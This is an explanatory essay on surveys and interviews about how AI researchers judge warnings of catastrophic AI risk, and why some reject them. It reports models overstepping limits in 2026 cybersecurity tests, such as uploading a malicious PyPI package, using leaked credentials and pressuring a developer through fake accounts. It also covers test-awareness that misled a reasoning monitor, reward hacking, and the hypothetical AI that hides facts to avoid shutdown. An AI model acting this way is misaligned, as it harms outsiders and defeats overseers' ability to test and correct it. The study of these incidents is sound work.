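| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

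Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, which is surely more than their share of the field. But even if all of them agreed with the first statement, about 75% of the other participants must have agreed too for the total to reach 77%.

The first two shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the participants agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate those risks. These views are compatible, since someone can think that the public debate exaggerates a danger and still want competent people to work on it. Field found that the experts' beliefs formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, but many individuals evidently held some beliefs from each.

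### How 3% and 77% can both be right

UCL asked for a person's single greatest worry, while Field asked whether a worry was legitimate. A researcher who fears misinformation most, but thinks AI researchers should also take catastrophic risks seriously, would count toward Field's 77% but not UCL's 3%. In principle, all of Field's participants could have answered UCL's question without mentioning extinction.

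UCL's data show how much the form of the question matters. When researchers could tick as many possible harms as they liked from a list, the use of personal data without consent was among the top three, along with disinformation and cybercrime. Yet only 4.0% named privacy as their greatest worry, barely more than named existential risk. This doesn't mean that the other 96% don't care about privacy.

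The 77% of researchers who agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks can't all be counted as accepting the warnings. "Catastrophic risks" can include terrorism, war or economic collapse, none of which requires AI to escape control. One of Field's participants said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI, when it really comes from slow harms to society such as rising inequality. That person could still have agreed that researchers should be concerned. Participants could also agree without believing that a catastrophe was likely or that any particular action should be taken.

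### Putting a number on extinction

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed researchers several times since 2016, asking them more directly how likely the disaster is. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explained and defended them in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. In 2022 her team received 738 responses from authors at two leading conferences. In 2023 they wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

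The team randomly assigned participants different versions of the question about extinction. The simplest asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would wipe out humanity or leave it powerless in a similarly permanent and severe way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports that 1,321 people answered it in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Half of them gave 5% or more, and a minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean. The other versions, one of which asked only about the next hundred years, had medians of 5% or 10%.

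AI Impacts also asked how things would turn out if machines came to outperform people at every task. In 2022, 48% of participants gave at least a 10% chance that the outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2023 the share was 38%. The fall is hard to interpret because the team tripled the number of conferences and journals it recruited from between the two surveys. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016, well before ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI.

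A researcher who answers 5% expects AI not to cause extinction, but still sees a one-in-twenty chance of one of the worst disasters imaginable. That answer could count as sharing the concern or rejecting it, so people on either side can quote the result. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes halting the race to build such systems, asserts a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe, then cites the 38% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. But the other 62% gave it less than 10%. The answers do refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and Grace mainly uses them for that. She does not present them as reliable forecasts.

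Support for safety research is broader than belief in a large risk. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 machine learning researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) responded. Asked "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?", 68% wanted it to have a higher priority, compared with 49% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey.

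The large apparent change of opinion over three years may partly reflect a change in the definition of AI safety. Zhang and colleagues described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Nearly any engineer would want more of that, including one who finds talk of extinction absurd. The researchers they surveyed rated "value alignment", which the team defined as making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, as significantly less important than the American public did.

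### The dispute over the questions

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, to take its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that he liked some of them, but that many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that told people to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. Not every researcher accepts that assumption, and he thought that almost any answer given under it could support an alarming conclusion.

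This is a fair criticism of the question about extremely bad outcomes, which produced the 48% and 38% figures. It is much weaker against the 5% median, because the plainest version of the extinction question mentions only "future AI advances" and assumes nothing about such a machine. A researcher who thinks nobody will ever build one can answer zero.

Dietterich also objected more broadly that the survey focused on how much to worry, when the useful task is to analyse each risk carefully and set policy to reduce it. He doubted that most participants had done this analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He said the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that people were using such vague ideas to distract from more urgent problems.

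O'Donovan and colleagues have criticised the same survey on other grounds. They think asking experts for probabilities treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Some of its money has come from effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with its resources and has increasingly treated AI as an existential threat.

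Grace answered that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She said that funding for this kind of work had been easy to find, so her team had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to participants to get a more representative sample. On the wording, she pointed out that half the participants saw examples of everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Her team had also tested the questions by having people think aloud while they answered.

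She gives a good answer to the suspicion that one loaded phrase produced the result, since four different wordings gave medians of 5% or 10%. But every version asked participants to estimate the probability of extinction, so AI Impacts cannot tell how many would have raised the subject themselves. UCL's survey doesn't measure how many researchers would have taken it seriously if asked. Each team has criticised the other's survey, but the two are most useful together.

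### Who chooses to answer

In all of these surveys, more than four fifths of the people invited did not take part. If they declined because of their opinions, the results could be badly wrong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how different a self-selected group's answers can be. Attendees at a public event on the subject at Harvard answered nearly the same question as AI Impacts' participants, and their median before the event was about 50%, ten times higher. Self-selection explains only part of this gap, because most attendees may not have been AI researchers and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

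AI Impacts did more than the other teams to reach researchers with no special interest in AI risk. Its 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and it paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, which suggests that the questions about extinction did not drive many people away. Among participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, the median estimate was also 5%.

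That last result is good evidence that the 5% figure isn't explained by worried researchers being more likely to respond. It also makes the figure weaker as expert opinion, because people who can hardly remember thinking about the question gave the same answer as everyone else. Some respondents may have written 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

Dietterich's refusal is an example of the opposite bias, in which sceptics stay away. Grace knows of a few such cases. Based on what she calls a tiny informal poll, she says they could account for something like 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks that unlikely. Others ignore surveys for more ordinary reasons. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not respond to her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that surveys attract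 more junior people as a result. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in their own sample: respondents had published less or had fewer citations than non-respondents, and were more likely to work in universities.

Mitchell also noticed that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who attend them are more likely to put present harms first, so including them might have lowered the estimates.

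UCL's survey is larger than AI Impacts', but it is more exposed to self-selection. The UCL team did not pay respondents, and AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%, counting only the responses the team analysed. It is hard to say which way self-selection would push the answers. UCL's respondents were enthusiastic about AI, with 87% thinking its benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey.

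Field's participants knew more about the survey's subject before they began. His consent form said that the survey would test their familiarity with AI safety and that they would read about a way AI could be a threat. Someone who thinks the subject is a waste of time had an obvious reason to stop there. The 77% may therefore be too high and the 17% too low. His comparisons between professions are even less reliable, because fewer than twenty of his participants worked in industry.

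### What researchers believe about one another

Researchers may also misjudge what their colleagues think. Grace says people have often assumed that nobody in AI worries about existential risk. A researcher who assumes this may keep quiet, which makes the assumption look correct to others.

The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey asked specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, for their own opinions and for predictions of how their colleagues would answer. Participants greatly overestimated how many colleagues thought that making existing systems larger could solve practical problems. Many had apparently assumed the opinion was common because it was voiced so prominently. Researchers could plausibly misjudge their colleagues' views on warnings about AI risk in the same way, but this finding is about methods and doesn't show that they do.

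The metasurvey found more concern about AI's dangers than the stereotype implies. IFLScience's *A third of AI researchers think AI could cause catastrophic outcomes* reports that 36% of participants found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century "on the level of all-out nuclear war", while 73% thought automation could plausibly change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some participants objected to the comparison with nuclear war and said they would have agreed to a milder statement. The survey's designers concluded that 36% was an underestimate of how many were seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That is probably true, but agreement with a milder statement would be weaker evidence of concern about extinction.

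### Disagreement without much hostility

Many researchers reject the warnings. In Field's survey, 43% thought people overstate catastrophic risks, and in AI Impacts' survey, half the participants put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or less. Only 17% of Field's participants agreed that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time", the statement that comes closest to measuring hostility. Participants from industry were the least likely to agree with it, even though they were the most inclined to think people overstate the risks. If researchers generally saw safety work as an attack on their projects, one would expect the most agreement from industry.

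The statement is flawed because it combines two claims, that safety work slows progress and that it wastes time. A researcher who is glad that safety work slows progress should disagree with the statement, because they don't think the time is wasted. So the 17% figure cannot show how many researchers think safety work slows their field, though it is better evidence of how many resent that work.

Researchers also accept some restraints on their own work. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 59% agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of AAAI in which 77% said they would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly. In their own survey, two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the effects.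 These answers would have surprised McCarthy, who feared that moral objections would lead outsiders to demand power over research. However, researchers who approve of a restraint in a questionnaire may still object to one that stops a particular project.

Some researchers in UCL's data express irritation, but much of it is aimed at exaggeration in general. More researchers named hype as their greatest worry than named existential risk, and the hype category includes complaints about people who oversell AI as well as people who demonize it. Among researchers who did not think AGI was inevitable, 10% named hype, compared with 2% of those who did. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

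Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment than those who did not (5% compared with 1%), but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The survey did not define AGI, so respondents may have had quite different systems in mind.

None of these teams asked researchers whether they felt attacked by the warnings, and approval of safety research is a poor measure of that. Dietterich, for example, refused to fill in a questionnaire that he thought sided with the doomers, but in the same interview he called for funding research to assess each of AI's risks and benefits carefully.

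## What reasons do researchers give for rejecting the arguments?

Most surveys record how many researchers are sceptical but not why. Dietterich had to explain his objections in an interview because the questionnaire had no good place for them. Vael Gates, who works to interest AI researchers in safety, interviewed researchers individually about their reasons. The objections Gates heard most often were about timing and engineering, and none of the common ones was that the warnings attack the field. Progress in AI has since badly weakened the claim that AGI is too far off to matter. The other objections have held up better, though mostly as claims about today's systems.

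### Ninety-seven conversations

Gates spoke with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The other five came through recommendations.

Gates put two arguments to the researchers, which correspond to the second and third steps of Russell's. The first was that highly intelligent systems will "fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody yet knows how to express these wishes mathematically. The second argument was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people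 switching them off or limiting them. The AI chief executive might notice that its plans fail when people shut it down, and that people approve plans after reading a one-page memo. It could then leave unfavourable facts out of the memo.

Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 40 never did. For the second argument, the numbers were 55 and 36. But 58 people called the first argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 called it both valid and invalid in the same conversation. Gates and the other analysts counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it. If they had instead counted anyone who ever called it invalid as rejecting it, they would have reported that most researchers rejected the first argument.

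The figures have other weaknesses. Gates helped to sort the answers after arguing the case in person, and so could not judge them blind. Some interviewees may have agreed out of politeness. If people had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never come, Gates tended not to ask whether they would work on alignment, to avoid frustrating them. Only 55 people answered that question, and their answers are weak evidence about convinced sceptics.

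Researchers in computer vision and language processing were among the most doubtful. Between 57% and 62% of them never called the first argument valid, whether the analysts classified people by what they said in the interview or by their Google Scholar profiles. The share was about 30% in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error from rewards. Researchers in that subfield often see a system find an unintended way to earn its reward, so the argument may have sounded familiar. These groups had fewer than twenty members each, and some results depended on the classification method. Among deep learning specialists, the share was 55% of about ten people by one method and 35% of about 25 by the other. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, called the comparisons between subfields "chaotic" and advised readers not to trust them.

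### AGI is far off or impossible

Three quarters of the interviewees said at some point that people would eventually build AGI, which Gates described loosely as systems that might replace all current human jobs. About a third of them expected it within 50 years, and slightly more expected it to take between 50 and 200 years. Another 22% of the interviewees thought it would never happen, most often because they could not see current progress leading there. But of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would not happen, nine also gave an estimate of when it might.

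Gates concluded that expecting AGI is almost a prerequisite for worrying about it. But expecting AGI is far from sufficient, since many interviewees who did still rejected at least one of the two arguments.

Researchers had given similar reasons six years earlier, when AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked how far people's concerns about AI risk came from misunderstanding AI research. Of the 118 who answered, 74 also described the most important misunderstandings in their own words. AI Impacts sorted these descriptions into categories, placing some in more than one. The table leaves out the smaller and vaguer categories.

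| What worried people get wrong, according to researchers | Number of the 74 |
|---|---|
| They underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate | 13 |
| They think AI will control us or come into conflict with us | 11 |
| They overestimate the state of the art in other ways | 10 |
| They underestimate how far AI is from handling general, open-ended tasks | 9 |
| They expect AI to make humans obsolete | 7 |
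| Fiction influences them too much | 7 |
| They expect AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |
| They think AI will go outside its programming | 5 |
| They overestimate how far away strong AI is | 2 |

Grace (2017) thought that the complaints about the distance to human-level AI and about the state of the art expressed a single view, which she tried to state as well as she could. In this view, current AI looks impressive in the few examples people see, but those examples are a large part of what it can do. It often fails at slight variations on them, and it needs very well-specified problems. Nobody knows how to make a system that could live successfully in the world even as a rat, so human-level AI must be extremely far away.

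Grace tentatively concluded from this that general AI was further off than she had thought. But she suspected that the researchers had misunderstood the disagreement. Many of them assumed that nobody should worry about something decades before it happens, so they thought that anyone who was worried must expect dangerous AI soon. Often the worried people just thought that the work should start early. Grace admitted that her own question added to the confusion, because "people's concerns" covered both Russell's point about objectives and journalists' stories about killer robots.

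In 2016, researchers forecast when AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job. Some estimated the chance of this by various dates, and their median for the next ten years was 0%. That answer was right, since AI has not replaced AI researchers. Others named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and their median was 2066. A date that late is harder to defend now that developers watch for signs that their models are automating research.

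Anthropic sets a threshold meant to give early warning when its models start to automate research. METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI systems, had extensive access to the company's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's assessment, the models had become too good for the best tests to measure their ability to automate research.

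Some researchers still believe that current methods will never produce AGI. Only 27% of Field's participants thought that existing machine learning methods could do so, and one wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" This is a serious technical position, but it is no longer much reason to delay safety work. To justify waiting, a sceptic would have to be confident both that the current approach will stall and that nobody will soon find a better one.

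### Testing will catch the faults

Some interviewees said that people would test AI systems, find the problems and add safeguards before releasing the systems. Engineers make cars safe in roughly this way, by crashing a prototype, changing the design and crashing the next one. Early AI systems are also too weak to do much damage, so developers should be able to make most of their mistakes while the consequences are small.

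Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* describes car safety as the ideal model for AI safety research. But a powerful AI system, unlike a car in a crash test, might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so it could appear safer than it is.

Events in 2026 put the objection to an unusually direct test. That September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

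Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never run a test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that the scenario was simulated with signs that it was real. It has now added one, and thinks other gaps probably remain. A later search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents, but the fourth, from January, was found only in August, in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

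A defender of testing can reasonably say that this is how testing works, since the models misbehaved during tests and without their normal safeguards, and the developer found the problem, published it and improved its methods. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour. But the tests themselves harmed outsiders. A second kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated misled the monitor.

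Models' ability to recognise tests is a harder problem than gaps in the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, two newer models did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the experiment could not show what they would do if they believed the environment was real.

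This is why specialists can disagree about the same results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5 separately and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Testing clearly catches many faults, but a better score is weak reassurance when nobody is sure why it improved.

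### Alignment will come with ordinary engineering

Other interviewees expected researchers to solve alignment in the normal course of building AI. Two points support this view. A company cannot sell an assistant that ignores its customers' wishes, so every developer has a commercial reason to make AI do what people intend. Engineers also rarely solve a problem well before they have a working system to study. On this view, a separate alignment field is premature or redundant, just as civil engineering does not need a separate field for making bridges stay up.

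The usual reply is that companies lose business over failures customers can see, while the warnings are about failures that stay hidden until a system is powerful enough to do great harm. Another reply concerns the speed of development. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers objections he has heard in conversation, and describes developers as racing to build machines smarter than people without a reliable way to keep the machines' goals compatible with human ones. He agrees that the benefits could be immense if people solve the problems of control and coordination, but denies that a solution will arrive in time by default.

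Anthropic's results offer the optimists some support. In its replication of the break-in tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company also found that more alignment training reduced one of the underlying faults, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task. This training is fairly ordinary engineering, and it seems to have helped within months.

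However, 30% is a high rate for a severely harmful action, and Anthropic could not find a definite root cause. It called the subject "unsettled science" and said that it supports coordinated pacing of frontier AI, partly to give safety research time to keep up. Anthropic did this engineering itself, and it evidently doubts that safety work will keep up in the normal course of events.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, and called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic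 had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. If they are right, continuing ordinary engineering will not be enough to keep the risk low, because it also makes the models more capable.

Some of Gates's interviewees held a looser version of this idea, that companies, governments or society in general would keep the risks under control. People who say this may accept that there is a problem but think someone else should solve it.

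### Nobody would design such an objective

The most common objections to the argument about shutdown were that people would supervise the system and that nobody would give it a loss function that caused the problem. A loss function is the mathematical measure of error that training tries to reduce. The second objection assumes that designers choose this function and that no sensible designer would reward a machine for avoiding its off switch. For example, if the system writes a chief executive's memo and the memo must be honest, designers can penalise dishonest memos.

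Gates had tried to prevent this objection by explaining that the machine, as in Russell's version, needs only a task that being switched off would interrupt, not a survival instinct. The designer would so have to notice and penalise every harmful way of doing the task, including ways nobody has imagined. Interviewees who raised the objection may have missed this point, or they may have thought designers could do this well enough.

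Modern training weakens the objection in one respect, because developers do train models, by mistake, on objectives that nobody would knowingly choose. They train large models on many exercises, called environments, each with its own way of awarding success, instead of writing one objective and checking it carefully. Some of these environments contain mistakes. TechSpot reports that Anthropic, in a review in April 2026, flagged more than 10% of the environments it used to train its production models. The faults included broken tasks, misconfigurations and reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the designer wanted. In a separate experiment, a deliberately misaligned model trained on 80 vulnerable environments learned to attack simulated infrastructure and tamper with its own rewards.

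The break-ins also show a model seeking means that nobody had specified. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency before it found a free email service. This is mundane instrumental reasoning, and the testers' task was enough to produce it.

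The behaviour recorded in 2026 was much less severe than the warnings predict. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, and no attempt to evade oversight. One of them, an internal research model, broke into outside accounts and stopped after it identified them as real, but in most reruns it continued. Anthropic also checked whether its training had rewarded the biased interpretation of evidence, and found that the behaviour did not become more frequent as training went on. The 2026 record therefore supports the claim that designers specify objectives badly, but gives little support to the further claim that current systems try to keep themselves running.

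### People are misaligned too

Several interviewees replied that humans have alignment problems too, such as managers who chase bonuses at their company's expense and companies that pollute rivers. Nobody has given another person a perfectly specified goal, yet contracts, courts and competition limit most of the damage. If AI systems are no worse than people, the harm from AI systems should also be limited. A related objection was that alignment need not be perfect.

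This is probably the most underrated objection, because it challenges the step from "the system's goals differ from ours" to "disaster follows", which is easy to skip in a short version of the argument. The answer to it is that courts and competition restrain people because no single person can overpower or outwit everyone else, and because rule-breakers have to live among those who enforce the rules. A system that was much more capable than any human group, or that could run as thousands of copies, would not face the same limits.

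So far, AI misbehaviour has stayed within human limits. Each of the runs that led to a break-in involved a single copy of a model working for 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found no coordination between copies. A reckless human hacker could have done much the same harm. But Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models could not do more, so the comparison with people would become less reassuring as the models grew more capable. The objection is consistent with expecting AI to stay near human level for a long time, but it is hard to combine with the belief that superintelligence is coming soon.

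### Misuse matters more

Seventeen interviewees said that people who misuse AI are a bigger problem than AI that pursues the wrong goals, and 11 said that AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. The argument for worrying about misuse first is that criminals and hostile governments already exist, so nobody has to predict how a future machine will behave. Researchers in UCL's survey named malicious use as their greatest worry more often than anything else.

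This objection is about priorities, and a person can hold it while accepting every step of Russell's argument. It is a reason to reject the warnings only if attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Some critics say the warnings do draw attention away from present harms.

Misuse and misalignment now overlap considerably. The skills that Mythos 5 used without permission are the ones a criminal would want to use. The same safeguards can also help with both problems. Anthropic calculated that the filters that restrict cyberattacks in one of its public models would have blocked the three break-ins it studied in depth. The company's own ratings also give little support for ranking misuse far above misalignment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for one kind of chemical and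 biological misuse, though not above "low", after discovering that a filter had had a gap for eleven months.

### Tools and agents

Researchers who hold one of these objections often hold several. Field used an AI model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews and turned them into the nine statements that his 111 experts rated. He then looked at which answers tended to occur together.

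In one cluster of beliefs, AI is a controllable tool. People who agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving system and that others overstate catastrophic risks. They were more likely to want AGI soon. In the other cluster, AI is an uncontrollable agent. People who believed that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to believe that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field connected two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant, which is a fairly low threshold.

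The clusters may explain why some conversations go badly, since each side can easily conclude that the other does not understand the subject. To a researcher who thinks of AI as software, a warning that it could escape control sounds like a basic mistake about what software is. One of Field's participants listed as a misconception not seeing that current language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". A safety researcher who hears this may think the sceptic has not considered that a system can pursue a task persistently without motives of its own.

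The break-ins fit each picture only in part. The models kept to the exercise they had been given, as a tool would, but they chose harmful means over many hours without any human involvement. The break-ins also complicate the claim about the off switch, which 35% of Field's participants agreed with. Nobody had to overcome a model's resistance to turn it off, but Anthropic did not learn until August that a model had needed turning off in January.

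Field, who suspects that unfamiliarity causes much of the scepticism, asked participants how well they knew four terms:

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (aiming AI at what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

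Field's results show that 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and that at least 37% had heard of it, since that many knew at least a little about it. His abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which makes the experts look much more ignorant than they were. The abstract also has a trivial slip, giving 78% as the share who thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, where the text and table have 77%.

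Researchers who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those more familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others. But the group that knew scalable oversight had only about 26 people and probably included most of the safety researchers, whose answers are weak evidence of how learning the term would affect a computer vision specialist's views.

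Gates's interviews suggest that ignorance explains less of the rejection. People who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the arguments. Of the 55 who called the first argument valid, 30 had not heard of AI alignment before. They found the argument reasonable after only a few minutes' explanation, while some people who knew the subject rejected it.

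Researchers who accepted both arguments had, on average, a higher h-index than the sceptics. The h-index measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. Those who accepted both arguments also tended to work at higher-ranked universities, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. Gates tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance.

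In Field's data, the most concerned participants knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning, and the safety researchers were weaker on technical topics such as Markov random fields, a way of modelling how many variables depend on one another. A sceptic could reverse Field's explanation, using the same kind of correlation to argue that people worry about AI because they don't know enough about how it works.

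## Do career, money and self-image explain the resistance?

A sceptic who thinks worried people don't understand machine learning and a worried person who thinks sceptics don't understand AI safety at least agree that better information would help. A less hopeful explanation is that researchers reject the warnings because accepting them would cost too much. The cost could be of three kinds:

- Career. A researcher who decides that the danger is real may feel obliged to leave the subject in which they have built up their publications, students and reputation.
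- Money. If the public or governments come to share the fear, salaries, company shares and research grants may shrink.
- Self-image. A researcher who sees AI as a gift to humanity has to consider that it may do enormous harm.

If careers matter most, the researchers whose careers depend most on current methods should be the most dismissive of warnings. If money matters most, researchers in companies should be more dismissive than those in universities. If self-image matters most, the researchers proudest of what they have built should be the most dismissive, wherever they work.

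Career, money and self-image would all work through motivated reasoning, which rarely feels like dishonesty. People tend to stop checking a conclusion they like after finding a couple of good reasons for it, but keep looking for a flaw in one they dislike. Since most arguments have a flaw somewhere, they usually find one.

Scientists do this too. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent versions of a manuscript to 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviour modification, a field that uses rewards to change how people act. The manuscript examined a common criticism of the field, that rewards weaken people's own interest in a task. Every version described the same methods, but the results differed. Reviewers were much harsher when the results went against their own theoretical views, and they found more fault with the methods. In 2015, Ian Handley and colleagues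 asked university staff to judge a summary of a study that had found bias against women among science professors. In science and engineering departments, men rated the study lower than women did.

Neither experiment involved AI, and neither isolates the effect of career, money or self-image. Mahoney's reviewers may have been defending a theory they sincerely believed, and the women in the later experiment may have rated the study too favorably.

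### Bengio's change of mind

In May 2023 a BBC headline described Yoshua Bengio as feeling "lost" over his life's work. Bengio had never said so, and he explained what he meant in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023).

He had worked on AI since 1986, mostly as pure science. When AI became an industry, he began to think about its social effects and helped draw up a declaration on responsible AI. He then read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument about misaligned objectives, but did not take in "what it meant emotionally for me and my own career". He continued his research, which aimed to give deep learning the ability to reason deliberately. He was glad that other people studied safety and was "somehow looking the other way".

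He had reasons for this that many researchers still give. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He also expected society to enjoy large benefits long before any danger arose, and he thought nobody could design safety mechanisms for an unknown kind of machine.

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He had also worked for more than two years on his own method, which might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed an open letter in favor of caution with systems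 more powerful than GPT-4. After reading more about safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make such systems controllable.

Bengio found this painful because most people want to see themselves as good and are motivated by believing that their work is useful. He thought it natural for people to brush aside the possibility that they had contributed to something terrible, or to look for comfort "in reassuring arguments". He told Time it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been "building a bomb". He wrote that he often thought of his 20-month-old grandchild, and that on some days he wished he could push the subject away.

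The essay is good evidence that his self-image was at stake, since few people would invent such an unflattering story about themselves. It is weaker evidence that self-image had held him back. Accepting the danger would have been painful in 2019 too, but by 2023 the evidence about timing had changed, and his opinion changed with it. An unbiased researcher who thought human-level AI was a century away might have behaved exactly as he did. But he had thought it might be only decades away, and he had already accepted the logic of Russell's argument. His phrase about looking the other way suggests he now thinks he should have done more, though he wrote it after changing his mind, when his earlier calm was bound to look like evasion.

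Drawing on his own experience, Bengio asked people with strong positions on either side, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty. He assumed that his own thinking was still biased. He objected equally to ridiculing the warnings as science fiction and to announcing that doom is certain.

### Professors and doctoral students

Marius Hobbhahn was a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, when he wrote *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022). He counted between 100 and 200 conversations, including brief chats beside a conference poster and talks to groups. Most were with other doctoral students. He found that more senior academics were more likely to dismiss the problem quickly.

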